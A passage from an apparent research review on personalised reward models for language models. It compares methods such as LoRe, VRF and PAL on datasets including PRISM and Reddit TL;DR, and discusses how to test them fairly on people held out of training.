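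Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) report more transfer in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*. They trained a system on users' conversations in some domains and tested it on the same users in domains left out of training: politics, music, finance, beauty and food. Each user supplied five examples from the new domain. The win rate is how often an automatic evaluator preferred the system's reply to a reference reply.

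Ten existing methods lost between 11 and 19 points when they moved from familiar domains to new ones. The new method lost about 6, falling from 79.4% to 73.2%. It has three main parts. A written summary describes the user's stable preferences, drawn from their conversations in other domains. A set of learned inputs represents the new domain's conventions, which the system estimates from similar domains. The system also adjusts a small number of the language model's parameters to fit the user's five examples, starting from values that worked well for earlier users. A penalty keeps the parameters close to those values and weakens as the user supplies more examples.

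The next table shows what each part contributes, averaged over the five new domains.

| Version | Win rate with no examples | Win rate with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| User summary only | 55.8% | 59.3% |
| Plus inputs for the domain | 59.0% | 63.4% |
| Plus adjustment from a learned starting point | 59.2% | 68.4% |
| Plus the penalty (full method) | 59.5% | 73.2% |

The full method gained almost 14 points from five examples in the new domain, so the user's earlier conversations did not make those examples unnecessary. The first example helped most, raising the win rate from 54.7% to 66.9% in a separate comparison of example counts. This resembles the middle column of the table of contexts, where some of what the system knows about a person carries over but each new context still requires a few answers.

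It is less clear how much of the transfer comes from the person's own history. The win rate for users with no history was 43.5%, 16 points lower than for known users with no examples from the new domain. This gap is only a rough guide, because the two tests may differ in other ways. Part of every method's loss in a new domain could also come from the language model's unfamiliarity with the subject, rather than from a change in what the user wants.

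Some of what transferred was also simpler than a preference for a certain kind of reply. In one example from Wang, Han and colleagues, a user asks how to relax after a busy day, and the system suggests a historic neighbourhood, a history book and bubble tea, all of which match the user's known interests. Interests like these are easy to apply in a new domain. A preference for short or cautious answers may be harder to transfer, because what counts as short or cautious can depend on the subject.

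A written summary can also be reused for a different kind of task, because any language model can read it. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) tests summaries of preferences from dialogue data for recommending news articles, and reports especially large gains there. Personal weights fitted to one set of shared reward functions can't be reused this way, because they have no meaning in a system with different functions.

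## How is a model tested on people it has not learned from?

The theorems are too loose to give the number of questions a new person must answer, so researchers have to measure it on people whose answers were not used in training. Most recent papers on personalised reward models follow much the same procedure but apply it to very different data, and a score of 70% can be good on one dataset and poor on another.

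### The standard protocol

Bose and colleagues used this procedure to test LoRe, and Cai and colleagues later adopted it with small changes:

1. Divide the people at random into two equal groups.
2. Divide each person's answers into a training half and a test half.
3. Learn the shared parameters from the first group's training answers.
4. For each person in the second group, take a support set from their training half and fit their personal weights to it, keeping the shared parameters fixed.
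5. Count how many of that person's test answers the model predicts correctly, and average over people.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with support sets of different sizes.

A prediction is correct if the model assigns the higher reward to the reply the person chose. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so a model that gives the chosen reply a 51% chance scores as well as one that gives it 99%.

The last step produces a curve of accuracy against s, the number of answers from the new person. The curve shows how many answers are needed to reach any target accuracy. It should start at zero answers, because otherwise nobody can tell how much of the accuracy after five answers is due to those answers. Chen and colleagues suggest using the average of the earlier people's weights for a new person who hasn't answered anything yet.

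To find out whether s falls as the number of earlier people rises, the experimenter has to repeat the whole procedure with different numbers of earlier people and compare the curves. Barreto and colleagues did this with simulated people. On Reddit TL;DR, Bose and colleagues varied the number of answers from each earlier person but always used 20 earlier people.

### Other ways to divide the data

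The simplest alternative is to split each person's answers between training and testing, so that nobody is new to the model. Barreto and colleagues point out that the inventors of variational preference learning (VPL), which compresses a person's answers into a short code, tested it only in this way, even though it can adapt to newcomers. The standard protocol measures accuracy for both the people the model trained on and newcomers. If accuracy is much higher for the people it trained on, the model has probably memorised details about them that don't help with anyone else.

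When there are very few raters, an experimenter can train on all but one and test on that one, repeating this for each rater. Barreto and colleagues did this with ten reward models in place of people. The method makes good use of scarce data, but here it gives only ten results, and the training sets behind them are almost the same. Each reward model had also learned from many people's answers, which averages out some of their disagreement. Barreto and colleagues expect personalisation to help more with real individuals.

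A harder test than a random split would hold out a whole group, for example by training on people under 45 and testing on people over 45. In a random split, the new people come from the same population as the earlier ones, which PAL's theorem for new people also assumes. That assumption may not hold when a company launches its chatbot in a new country.

The nearest evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which used the average ratings of a random sample of people to choose one chatbot for everybody, then measured how well it suited others. When all 100 people in the sample were men, or white, or at least 45, people outside the group tended to get a chatbot that suited them less. A sample of 100 white people appeared to produce a better choice for the population as a whole than a representative sample of 100, but a worse one for non-white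 people. A model can therefore do well on average across all held-out people and still fail a minority. Since everybody got the same chatbot, the experiment doesn't show how much a few answers from each newcomer would have improved the results for people it suited less.

### PRISM: many people, few answers

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people online and asked each to have six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the person, and two had to be about something controversial. The person wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four replies from different chatbots, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the top-rated chatbot. Researchers can turn the scores into pairwise choices by treating the higher-rated reply in each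 pair as the winner.

About 1,290 people remain in PRISM after those with fewer than six conversations are dropped. They are a large and varied group of real people with their own opinions, and nobody told them what a good reply looks like. But Bose and colleagues had only about four support answers for each newcomer and about as many for testing, so PRISM can't be used to measure what a tenth or twentieth answer would add. The chatbots were also told to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so the data contain little about who likes long replies.

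If a person gives four test answers, their measured accuracy can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Averages over hundreds of people are still informative, but figures for the people with the lowest accuracy are hard to interpret. If a model's true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person gave ten test answers, the lowest-scoring tenth of people would average about 37%. Cai and colleagues report 38% for the worst tenth on PRISM and conclude that some people are harder to learn. That may be true, but chance alone could produce a figure this low.

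Another difficulty is that people wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues found that older participants talked more about elections and travel, and that women and non-binary people talked more about gender than men did. Chatbots do better on some topics than others. In their example, men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 answers those questions poorly, so men appear to dislike GPT-4 when they have only asked it harder questions. A model could learn this pattern from a support set and predict the person's next few choices well without learning anything about their taste.

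Some of the disagreement is real, however. Kirk and colleagues looked for nearly identical prompts from different people, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked. People still preferred different replies.

### Reddit TL;DR: few people, many answers

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts, most of which were about relationships. Bose and colleagues kept the 40 workers who had given at least 50 answers; these workers had given about 4,000 each on average. With 2,000 test answers from one worker, a researcher can measure the model's accuracy for that worker to within about one percentage point, and the support set can grow to hundreds of answers. But only 20 workers are left to test as new people.

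The researchers who collected the data also trained the workers to agree with them. New workers practised on a shared set of comparisons and, for some of these, learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Workers who agreed with the researchers often enough and worked fast enough could stay, and the researchers later dismissed the weakest performers. The researchers also gave workers written instructions to put more weight on capturing the essence of a post than on style. These methods make sense for building one good summariser, but they create the problem with rubrics that Chen and colleagues described. A small gain on TL;DR is therefore weak evidence about people who judge by their own preferences.

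Some experiments use a second version of TL;DR, which keeps the posts and summaries but replaces the workers' choices with labels that follow summary length. If half of the simulated users always pick the longer summary and the other half the shorter one, a global reward model can't do better than 50%. A model that can measure length needs only one answer from a user to tell which group they belong to, and then scores 100%. On the original version, two workers who judge the same pair agree 72% of the time, so a global model can do much better than 50%, but the workers' inconsistency probably keeps every model well below 100%. A score of 70% would be poor on the length version but respectable on the original, so scores on the two versions can't be compared, even though papers may call both "TL;DR".

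### PersonalLLM: simulated people

In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) collected eight chatbot replies to each of 10,402 open-ended prompts and scored every reply with ten reward models. A simulated person is a set of ten weights, and their reward for a reply is the weighted sum of its ten scores. Researchers can create as many simulated people as they like, get any number of answers from each, and control how much these people disagree.

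This is the low-rank model with K = 10, and the weights follow the same rules as LoRe's. LoRe's success on PersonalLLM shows that the method can find low-rank structure where it exists, but is not evidence that real people's preferences have that structure. Zollo and colleagues say they don't claim to depict human behaviour closely, and they offer the dataset as a testing ground for methods.

The simulated users disagree with each other more than personas do. Personas are a common alternative, in which a model is given a description of a person and scores replies on that person's behalf. A single reply won a majority of the simulated users' votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% for personas.

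How much a held-out person differs from the people in the training data depends on α, which controls how each person's weights are spread across the reward models. When α is very small, nearly all of a person's weight falls on one reward model. Zollo and colleagues found that people already cluster tightly around the ten reward models at α = 0.01. Bose and colleagues used 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and called the last of these "very diverse". At 0.001, nearly all of their 1,000 earlier people and 1,000 newcomers are close copies of ten individuals, so a typical newcomer has about 100 near-duplicates in the training data. One test in *PAFO* (2026) assigns 500 simulated users to only five types. In populations like these, most "unseen" users are nearly identical to users in the training data.

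The questions are also easier than real ones, because Bose and colleagues paired the reply that scored highest of the eight for each simulated person with the one that scored lowest. This leaves out the close comparisons that make up much of real preference data.

### People are the unit of sampling

Suppose a model's true accuracy averages 65% across people, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If it is tested on 20 held-out people, the average has a standard error of at least 8/√20, or about 1.8 points, however many answers each person gives. More answers per person give a more precise measure of how well the model does for these 20 people, but not of how well it would do for another 20.

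The next table adds the noise from a limited number of test answers. Its last two rows are for tests roughly the size of the TL;DR and PRISM tests.

| Held-out people | Test answers each | Test answers in all | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 1.8 |
| 643 | 4 | 2,572 | 1.0 |

PRISM gives a more precise average than TL;DR with about a fifteenth of the answers. Treating the 40,000 TL;DR answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.24 points, more than seven times too small. Kirk and colleagues avoid this mistake in their analysis of topics by grouping each person's conversations when they calculate standard errors. They also found that samples of 100 people gave very noisy rankings of chatbots.

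A comparison between two methods can be more precise than either method's score, because both are tested on the same people. If one method's advantage over the other has a standard deviation of 3 points across 20 people, the average advantage has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Readers need each person's result under both methods to calculate this, but papers often print only the averages.

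The "±" figures in Bose and colleagues' and Cai and colleagues' tables are standard deviations across 20 repeats of each experiment, each with a different random split. But the TL;DR splits all divide the same 40 workers, and each worker is a newcomer in about half of them. The 20 results are therefore not independent, and a significance test that treated them as independent would exaggerate the evidence. With the same 8-point spread between workers, the average over all 40 would have a standard error of about 1.3 points as an estimate for other workers, even after a thousand splits.

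### Leaks, tuning and missing baselines

When data is split by person, the same questions can still appear in both training and testing. TL;DR workers got 10–20% of their comparisons from a shared pool, so a newcomer's test can include comparisons that earlier workers answered in training. With 100 training answers from each of 20 earlier workers, this could affect at most about 8% of test questions, even if everybody saw the whole pool. This overlap would mostly help the model learn the popular answer, so it would raise the global model's score too. The cleanest solution is to split by both person and prompt, as Bose and colleagues did on PersonalLLM, so that newcomers' test prompts are also new to the model.

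A subtler leak occurs when a developer uses the held-out people to choose settings, such as the number of shared functions or the length of training. Suppose ten settings are equally good, but their scores on these people differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The best of the ten will look about 1.1 points better than average. Advantages of this size are common in the field, so the choice of settings could produce one by chance alone. Cai and colleagues chose the length of training by "held-out evaluation", which is safe only if those people were not also in the final test. Choosing settings on a third group of people avoids the problem. PRISM has plenty of people for this, but with 40 TL;DR workers, a third group would leave even fewer for the test.

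The baselines determine what a good result shows. Beating a global reward model shows that adapting to the person helps, but the newcomer's own answers might have been enough for that. To show that data from earlier people reduced the number of answers needed from the newcomer, the personalised model has to beat an individual model fitted to the support set alone. Bose et al. and Cai et al. include a global model but no individual one. A third useful baseline puts the support set into a language model's prompt, which tests whether a special reward model is needed. Cai et al. and Barreto et al. include versions of this.

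Another check is to replace each person's support set with a stranger's. If accuracy stays the same, the model hasn't learned anything specific to that person from their own answers.

### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, did include individual models. They compared eight methods under the same conditions, mostly using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

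- a ready-made reward model with no further training
- a global reward model
- an individual reward model for each user
- a conditional model, which is a single model with the user's ID added to the prompt
- a "personalised reward model", which learns a code for each user and trains on a mixture of personal and general predictions
- VPL
- group preference optimisation (GPO), a small network that learns from many users how to predict a choice from a few earlier ones
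- retrieval, which puts the user's three most relevant past choices into a language model's prompt

The users in the TL;DR dataset are its five most prolific workers, and those in PersonalLLM are eight of its reward models, each treated as one user. The third dataset, P-SOUPS, has six simulated users with opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. The table shows accuracy on new pairs for people already in the training data, using each dataset's largest training set.

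| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Global | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| Individual | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Conditional | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| Personalised reward model | 88% | 68% | 86% |
| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| GPO | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Retrieval | 51% | 49% | 48% |

The individual models, which learn only from each user's own answers, came second on both simulated datasets, and sharing across people added only 2 and 6 points. In theory, sharing should help most when there are few answers, but the opposite happened here. With 1,000 training pairs, the personalised reward model only matched the individual models on PersonalLLM (both 74%) and was far behind them on P-SOUPS (55% against 74%). This doesn't contradict the theorems, because six or eight users are too few to help much in learning what people have in common. But it does show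 that learning from a few people with opposite tastes together can make each person's preferences harder to learn.

One PersonalLLM user disagreed with the majority on two-thirds of pairs. The global model correctly predicted 35% of this user's choices, the personalised reward model 57% and the individual model 71%.

Dong and colleagues then tested adaptation to new users with 30, 100 or 300 pairs each. Most of the methods can't adapt to a new user without changes, so the team added two simple methods that can. The first finds the most similar earlier user and applies that user's reward model. The second trains the global model a little further on the new user's pairs.

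| Method | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Most similar earlier user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Global, trained further | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

An individual model trained on the user's full data scored 85%, so GPO came close with 30 pairs and matched it with 100. The test did not include an individual model trained on only 30 pairs, but in the earlier experiment individual models scored 74% after training on 1,000. If the two experiments are comparable, learning from other users' answers meant each new user had to answer hundreds fewer questions.

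The two tests may not be comparable. GPO did better for new users with 30 pairs than for users already in its training data, where it reached 81% with 100,000 pairs. New users should be harder, so the tests probably differ in their users or their pairs. The choice of users matters a great deal, since GPO's accuracy on the eight original users ranged from 46% to 84%. Its average score over eight such users would have a standard error of more than 5 points. Dong and colleagues also ran this test only on PersonalLLM, so it involved no real people.

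The paper also reports that personalised models did worse on a standard test of safety and reasoning, and calls this loss a "personalisation tax". For individual models trained on P-SOUPS, the safety score fell from 92% to 82% and reasoning from 84% to 77%. But the global model trained on the same data fell further, to 70% and 58%, so much of the loss seems to come from training on those data rather than from personalisation.

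### The ceiling set by people's own consistency

Dong and colleagues define the *room for personalisation* as the gap between a global model's accuracy and how consistent people are with themselves. The users in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM are simulated and perfectly consistent, so the room is 51 points on P-SOUPS and 26 on PersonalLLM. The best personalised model beat the global one by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR. The room on TL;DR is unknown because nobody had measured the workers' consistency.

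This definition counts some errors unrelated to personal taste. On TL;DR, the majority vote of the five workers matched each worker's own choices 81–87% of the time, while the global model scored 64%. (Each worker's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises the match somewhat.) A better global model could close much of that gap without knowing who was answering. Personalisation is needed only for accuracy beyond what the best possible global model could reach.

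Consistency also needs converting before it can serve as a ceiling on accuracy. Take the person who picks a short reply over a long one 73% of the time. If they answer the same question twice, without remembering the first answer, the two answers match with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. Yet a model that always predicts the short reply is right 73% of the time. In general, if a share c of repeated answers match, the highest possible accuracy lies between c and

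(1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2.

The upper limit applies when every question is equally hard for the person, and the lower limit applies when the person is equally likely to give either answer to some questions and always gives the same answer to the rest.

| Repeated answers that match | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 72% | 72–83% |
| 85% | 85–92% |
| 90% | 90–95% |

The 72% agreement between different TL;DR workers doesn't show how much room there is for personalisation. If each worker also matched their own earlier answers 72% of the time, they would all have the same tastes and differ only by chance, so there would be nothing to personalise. If they matched their own answers 90% of the time, the disagreement between workers would mostly reflect taste. For any question, agreement with oneself minus agreement with others equals twice the variance, across people, in the probability of choosing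 a given option. Asking people the same questions again would therefore measure how much they differ.

Hardly anyone has measured how often people repeat their own choices between chatbot replies. Dong and colleagues assume that human consistency is at most about 0.9, citing a range of 0.7 to 0.9 that psychologists consider desirable for questionnaires. That range is for Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items in a questionnaire vary together, not the share of choices that people repeat. HugAgent's figure of 84.8% comes from repeated answers, but they were opinions about public policy. Neither PRISM nor TL;DR comes with a comparable figure. It would be easy to obtain, since asking each of 643 people one question twice would give the average rate of matching answers with a standard error of about 1.6 points.

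## What have tests on new people found?

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted new people's choices better than a global reward model on all three of their datasets, by 2 to 10 percentage points. The table shows accuracy on new people, with the standard deviation over 20 repeats.

| Dataset | Earlier people | New people | Answers from each new person | Global model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
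| PersonalLLM ("very diverse") | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% ± 1.3 | 93.3% ± 1.0 |
| TL;DR, 100 answers per earlier person | 20 | 20 | 50 | 60.0% ± 1.2 | 66.2% ± 1.2 |
| TL;DR, 150 answers per earlier person | 20 | 20 | 50 | 64.3% ± 1.3 | 66.7% ± 1.1 |
| PRISM | 643 | 643 | about 4 | 61.0% ± 1.2 | 71.0% ± 1.0 |

The PersonalLLM result is the least surprising, because nine answers only have to show which of ten reward models a new person most resembles. In the most uniform population Bose and colleagues tried, the global model reached 93.1% and LoRe reached 96.1%.

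On TL;DR, LoRe's advantage over the global model depended on how much data the global model had. Fifty more answers from each earlier worker raised the global model's accuracy by 4.3 points and LoRe's by only 0.5. Each worker had given about 4,000 answers, so there was enough unused data to test whether the gap would close completely.

LoRe's gain is largest on PRISM, even though PRISM has the fewest answers per person. The other personalised methods did badly there. PAL fell from 70.8% for earlier people to 59.0% for new ones, and VPL fell from 64.6% to 58.2%. LoRe scored 71.0% for both groups.

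### How could four answers add ten points?

LoRe's shared functions and the global model are all weighted sums of the 4,096 numbers that describe a reply. If everybody had the same personal weights, LoRe would be a global model of the same kind. Its advantage with new people must therefore come from the about four answers each of them gives or from some difference in training.

Four answers can in principle hold enough information to raise accuracy by ten points. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *FSPO* that N choices between two options can distinguish up to 2^N kinds of person, so four choices can distinguish up to 16. But a ten-point gain also requires people to disagree a great deal. Suppose they belong to two equally large camps whose reward functions favour different replies on 59% of pairs, and each person follows their camp's function 77% of the time. A global model would do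 no better than chance on the disputed pairs, so its overall accuracy would be about 61%. Four answers would identify a new person's camp correctly about 81% of the time and raise accuracy to 71%.

These match the PRISM scores, so the result is possible. But in such a population, two strangers would agree on only 56% of pairs, and other personalised methods should also detect a division that deep. The calculation also assumes that the system has to learn only one number about each new person. Bose and colleagues chose K, the number of shared functions, from values between 2 and 50. The weights sum to 1, so the system has one number to learn when K = 2 but 19 when K = 20, far more than four answers can determine.

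Training could explain part of the gap. The 643 earlier people gave about 2,500 answers, fewer than the global model's 4,096 coefficients, so many different sets of coefficients can fit every answer perfectly. Which set the developer gets depends on details such as when training stops. The global model might therefore have scored higher than 61.0% if it had been trained differently.

### What happened when other teams ran LoRe

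Cai and colleagues later ran LoRe, PAL and VPL as baselines for a new method of their own, and so did Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The next table shows how many points each method gained or lost on new people relative to the global model in the same paper. The TL;DR rows use 150 answers from each earlier worker.

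| Dataset and method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM: LoRe | +10.0 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| PRISM: PAL | −2.0 | −2.8 | +0.6 |
| PRISM: VPL | −2.8 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| TL;DR: LoRe | +2.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| TL;DR: PAL | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| TL;DR: VPL | −1.6 | −0.3 | −3.7 |
| PersonalLLM: LoRe | +6.9 | – | −1.9 |
| PersonalLLM: PAL | +0.1 | – | −1.2 |
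| PersonalLLM: VPL | +0.1 | – | −3.6 |

LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM disappeared in both later papers. Its gain on TL;DR, with 100 answers per earlier worker, shrank from 6.2 points in the original paper to 0.8 in Cai and colleagues' paper and 2.0 in Lee and colleagues'.

The three papers' experiments differed. Lee and colleagues replaced LoRe's fixed descriptions of replies with a small language model (Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters) and trained the whole model for every method. They also took more pairs from each PRISM conversation, giving them nearly ten answers per newcomer. That should have made personalisation easier, but LoRe still did slightly worse than the global model.

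Cai and colleagues stayed closer to the original, using fixed descriptions from the same family of reward models. Even so, the reward model without further training scored 62.6% on new TL;DR workers in their paper and 57.3% in Bose and colleagues'. A fixed model should get the same score on the same pairs, so the two teams probably used different pairs, prepared the text differently or had different releases of the model. Scores from different papers therefore can't be compared directly.

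Each team also had more reason to get good results from its own method than from its rivals'. Bose and colleagues ran PAL and VPL on different datasets but kept the settings from the original code. In all three papers, the team's own method performed best. Still, two teams using different models and different pairs found no gain for LoRe on PRISM. Cai and colleagues tried six personalised baselines on PRISM, and none beat the global model by more than 0.3 points for new people.

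### Learning where to start

LoRe fits a new person's weights from scratch, so a few unusual answers can change them a lot. Cai and colleagues' method, Meta Reward Modeling, instead starts from weights that were easy to adapt to earlier people. It uses only two shared functions and adjusts a new person's weights in a single step.

In training, the method gives more weight to people whose choices it predicts badly. After adapting to each person in a batch, it sets the weight of their penalty by comparing that penalty with the batch's median. The weight is 0.5 for a penalty at the median, 0.73 for one that is 0.5 above it, and 0.27 for one that is 0.5 below. Cai and colleagues found that concentrating the weight further on the worst-predicted people made the model less accurate overall and didn't help those people.

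For new people, the method scored 65.2% on PRISM against 64.2% for the global model, with a standard deviation of about half a point over 20 splits. On TL;DR it scored 69.6% against 67.8% with 100 answers from each earlier worker, and 69.8% against 68.2% with 150. Part of this advantage comes from a newer base model that most of the baselines did not use. With the older base model, the gains were 0.7 points on PRISM, and 1.2 and 1.3 points on TL;DR with 100 and 150 answers.

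Without the learned starting point, accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the global model. But this starting point is the same for everybody, so it can help without any personalisation. When Cai and colleagues reduced the number of shared functions from two to one, accuracy fell only slightly. With one function, the personal weight only multiplies every reward, so everybody gets the same ranking of replies unless the weight turns negative. Much of the gain over the standard global model may therefore come from better training of the shared part.

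The reported settings support the same conclusion. Cai and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, whose first step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, which was 0.001 for PRISM. Unless the starting weights were also tiny, a change of that size could reverse a predicted preference only when the two options were nearly tied.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

Lee and colleagues' method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), estimates a new person's preferences and how uncertain that estimate is. A neural network maps each of the person's answers to a position in a 64-dimensional space, with a variance for every dimension. VRF then averages the positions, giving more weight to those with lower variance. If, in one dimension, one answer gives a position of 1 with a variance of 1 and another gives 3 with a variance of 4, the first counts four times as much. The combined position is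 1.4, with a variance of 0.8.

Each shared reward function also has a position and a spread in this space. A function gets more weight the closer its position and spread are to the new person's. VRF therefore doesn't fit anything to the new person. Computing the weights takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for LoRe, PAL and PReF, not counting the time the language model takes to process the answers.

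VRF also moves its predictions closer to 50% when the shared functions disagree. Suppose two equally weighted functions put the reward difference between two replies at 3 and −1. The average is 1, which would normally give a 73% chance that the person picks the first reply. VRF shrinks the difference to 0.62 and predicts 65%. This never changes which reply it predicts the person will pick, but it reduces how much the model learns during training from pairs on which the functions disagree.

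| Dataset | Answers from each new person | Global model | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM ("very diverse") | 9 | 90.5% ± 0.4 | 95.1% ± 0.3 |
| TL;DR, 150 answers per earlier person | 50 | 60.4% ± 0.6 | 62.4% ± 1.1 |
| PRISM | about 10 | 60.2% ± 0.9 | 61.6% ± 0.5 |

The spreads are over five repeats. The largest gain, 4.6 points, was for simulated people. On the two datasets of real people, VRF gained 2.0 and 1.4 points, close to Meta Reward Modeling's 1.6 and 1.0.

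These small gains depend on the details of the method. Without the adjustment for disagreement, VRF scored 58.1% on new PRISM participants, two points below the global model. In a separate comparison on PRISM, increasing the language model's size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy on new people only from 60.6% to 61.2%, so the data, rather than the model's ability to read, seems to limit accuracy there.

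On PRISM, VRF's probabilities improved more than its accuracy. The average gap between the predicted probability of a choice and how often people made it fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7, but in the larger TL;DR setting it rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2. Where the probabilities are accurate, a system could use them to decide whether to ask another question.

Lee and colleagues also tested PReF on PersonalLLM. Its score of 94.4% for earlier people was among the best of any method, but it scored only 81.1% for new people, more than nine points below the global model.

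### Borrowing from similar people

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) treats a new person as a blend of earlier people who gave similar answers. It builds a network that links each person to the replies they preferred and rejected, and uses it to learn a list of numbers describing each person. For a new person, it finds earlier people who preferred at least one of the same replies and checks how well their predicted tastes explain the new person's answers.

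For example, suppose the system's model of Ana gives each of the newcomer's eight choices a probability of 0.8, and its model of Ben gives each 0.6. Under the simplest setting, Ana's model gets about 10 times as much weight in the blend as Ben's, since (0.8/0.6)^8 ≈ 10.

The experiment used 10,000 earlier people and 100 new ones, all simulated and divided into two or four groups with different priorities, such as helpfulness or honesty. Choi and colleagues compared the method with an "oracle" that was given each person's group and had a separate model for each group. The next table shows accuracy on new people for the smaller of two base models.

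| Groups | Answers from each new person | Global model | CoPL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 62.8% ± 0.6 | 63.9% ± 0.5 | 64.7% ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 55.7% ± 0.6 | 61.6% ± 0.1 | 61.3% ± 0.4 |

With four groups, CoPL did as well as the oracle. Fitting a newcomer's numbers directly to their 16 answers gave only 59.2%, and a plain average of the similar people gave 59.9%. Borrowing from earlier people works well here partly because at least 2,500 of them share each newcomer's exact priorities. Real people may have no such close matches. The newcomer also has to judge some of the same replies as earlier people, because CoPL has no other way to link them.

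The network was much more accurate than the final reward model. For earlier people, it correctly predicted 85% of choices with two groups and 90% with four, but only between replies already in the network. On new replies, the reward model had to work from the text, and its accuracy was 64% with two groups and 63% with four. Sharing answers across people was enough to identify who was alike. Most of the remaining errors came from predicting each group's preferences on unfamiliar text, which the oracle also did poorly.

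### Training on invented people

Singh and colleagues' method, FSPO, avoids the shortage of real data by training a language model on more than a million choices made by simulated people. Each training prompt contains a few of one person's choices, followed by a new question. Training makes the reply this person would prefer more likely relative to the one they would reject. In one version, the model first writes a description of the person and then uses it to answer.

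The simulated choices have to be varied and consistent. To get varied replies, a language model first lists several viewpoints on a question, then writes a reply from each. If a simulated person's description is too vague to determine which reply they would prefer, the model adds a detail, such as a liking for hands-on experience, and that detail is kept for the person's later choices.

Replies personalised for simulated newcomers beat an unpersonalised model's 87% of the time on average. With real people, the figure was 70%, close to the 67% that PReF achieved with its volunteers. These are win rates for written replies, where 50% means no preference, so they aren't comparable with accuracy at predicting choices. The real participants had contributed nothing to training, and people like them were represented only by simulations. Simulated people can apparently replace, at least partly, the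 real people whose data would otherwise be used for training.

### Which methods keep improving with more answers?

Chen and colleagues give the most detailed figures for support sets of different sizes. They trained PAL on ten TL;DR workers and tested it on 31 others, using the version of the dataset in which summary length decides every choice. They assigned about 70% of the new workers to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones. PAL-A, unlike PAL-B, gives each person a single ideal point for all prompts.

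| Version of PAL | 10 answers | 20 answers | 50 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL-B, language model trained too | 91.6% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| PAL-B, language model fixed | 74.9% | 77.4% | 76.2% | 77.8% |
| PAL-A, language model trained too | 73.4% | 74.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| PAL-A, language model fixed | 50.1% | 50.6% | 50.5% | 50.4% |

The best version's accuracy barely changed from 10 answers on, as expected, since one answer is enough on this version of TL;DR. Its accuracy was 91.6%, with a spread that Chen and colleagues give as 0.5 points in one table and 1.4 in another. The remaining errors, about 8%, come from the shared part of the model, which a new person's answers can't correct.

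Chen and colleagues compare the 91.6% with 55.3% for a rival method, but that method doesn't use a new person's answers. Always predicting the longer summary would be a harder comparison, since it would be right about 70% of the time. Three of the four versions beat this by less than eight points or not at all. PAL-A with a trained language model scored 90.0% for earlier people, so it had learned about length, but its score for new people was not close to that even with 100 answers.

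On datasets with people's real choices, the teams disagree about what the curves look like.

| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Rises steadily | Rises noticeably only with more answers |
| PAL | Nearly flat | Rises |
| VPL | Nearly flat | Rises, and is strong with few answers |

Bose and colleagues attribute the flat curves to the codes PAL and VPL computed for a newcomer, which hardly changed as more answers came in. Lee and colleagues describe a related problem with VPL, whose codes can become uninformative when each person gives few answers. Neither problem is inevitable, since Cai and colleagues saw every method they tested, including Meta Reward Modeling, improve.

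Lee and colleagues varied the support set on PRISM from one answer to nine. VRF scored highest at every size, and its lead over PAL, the next best, was largest with a single answer (1.9 points). Cai and colleagues also found that their method's advantage was greatest with very few answers. Both methods rely on what earlier people had in common until the newcomer has given enough answers to rely on instead, much as hierarchical Bayes does in market research.

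A method can improve with more answers and still not be worth using, because it may start well below the global model. In the two re-runs, LoRe did worse than the global model on PRISM, where few answers were available, and slightly better on TL;DR with 50 answers. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, the personalised model overtook the global one between 5 and 10 answers. If real people's preferences are harder to learn than simulated ones, a new person may have to answer more questions than that before LoRe helps.

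The number of shared functions, or prototypes, also affects how long accuracy keeps improving as a person answers more questions. In simulations with four kinds of people, Chen and colleagues asked newcomers between 1 and 1,000 questions. With one prototype, extra answers made no difference because there were no weights to learn. With two, accuracy soon levelled off, and with more prototypes the model needed more answers, as the theory predicts.

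### Do newcomers need fewer answers when more people have come before?

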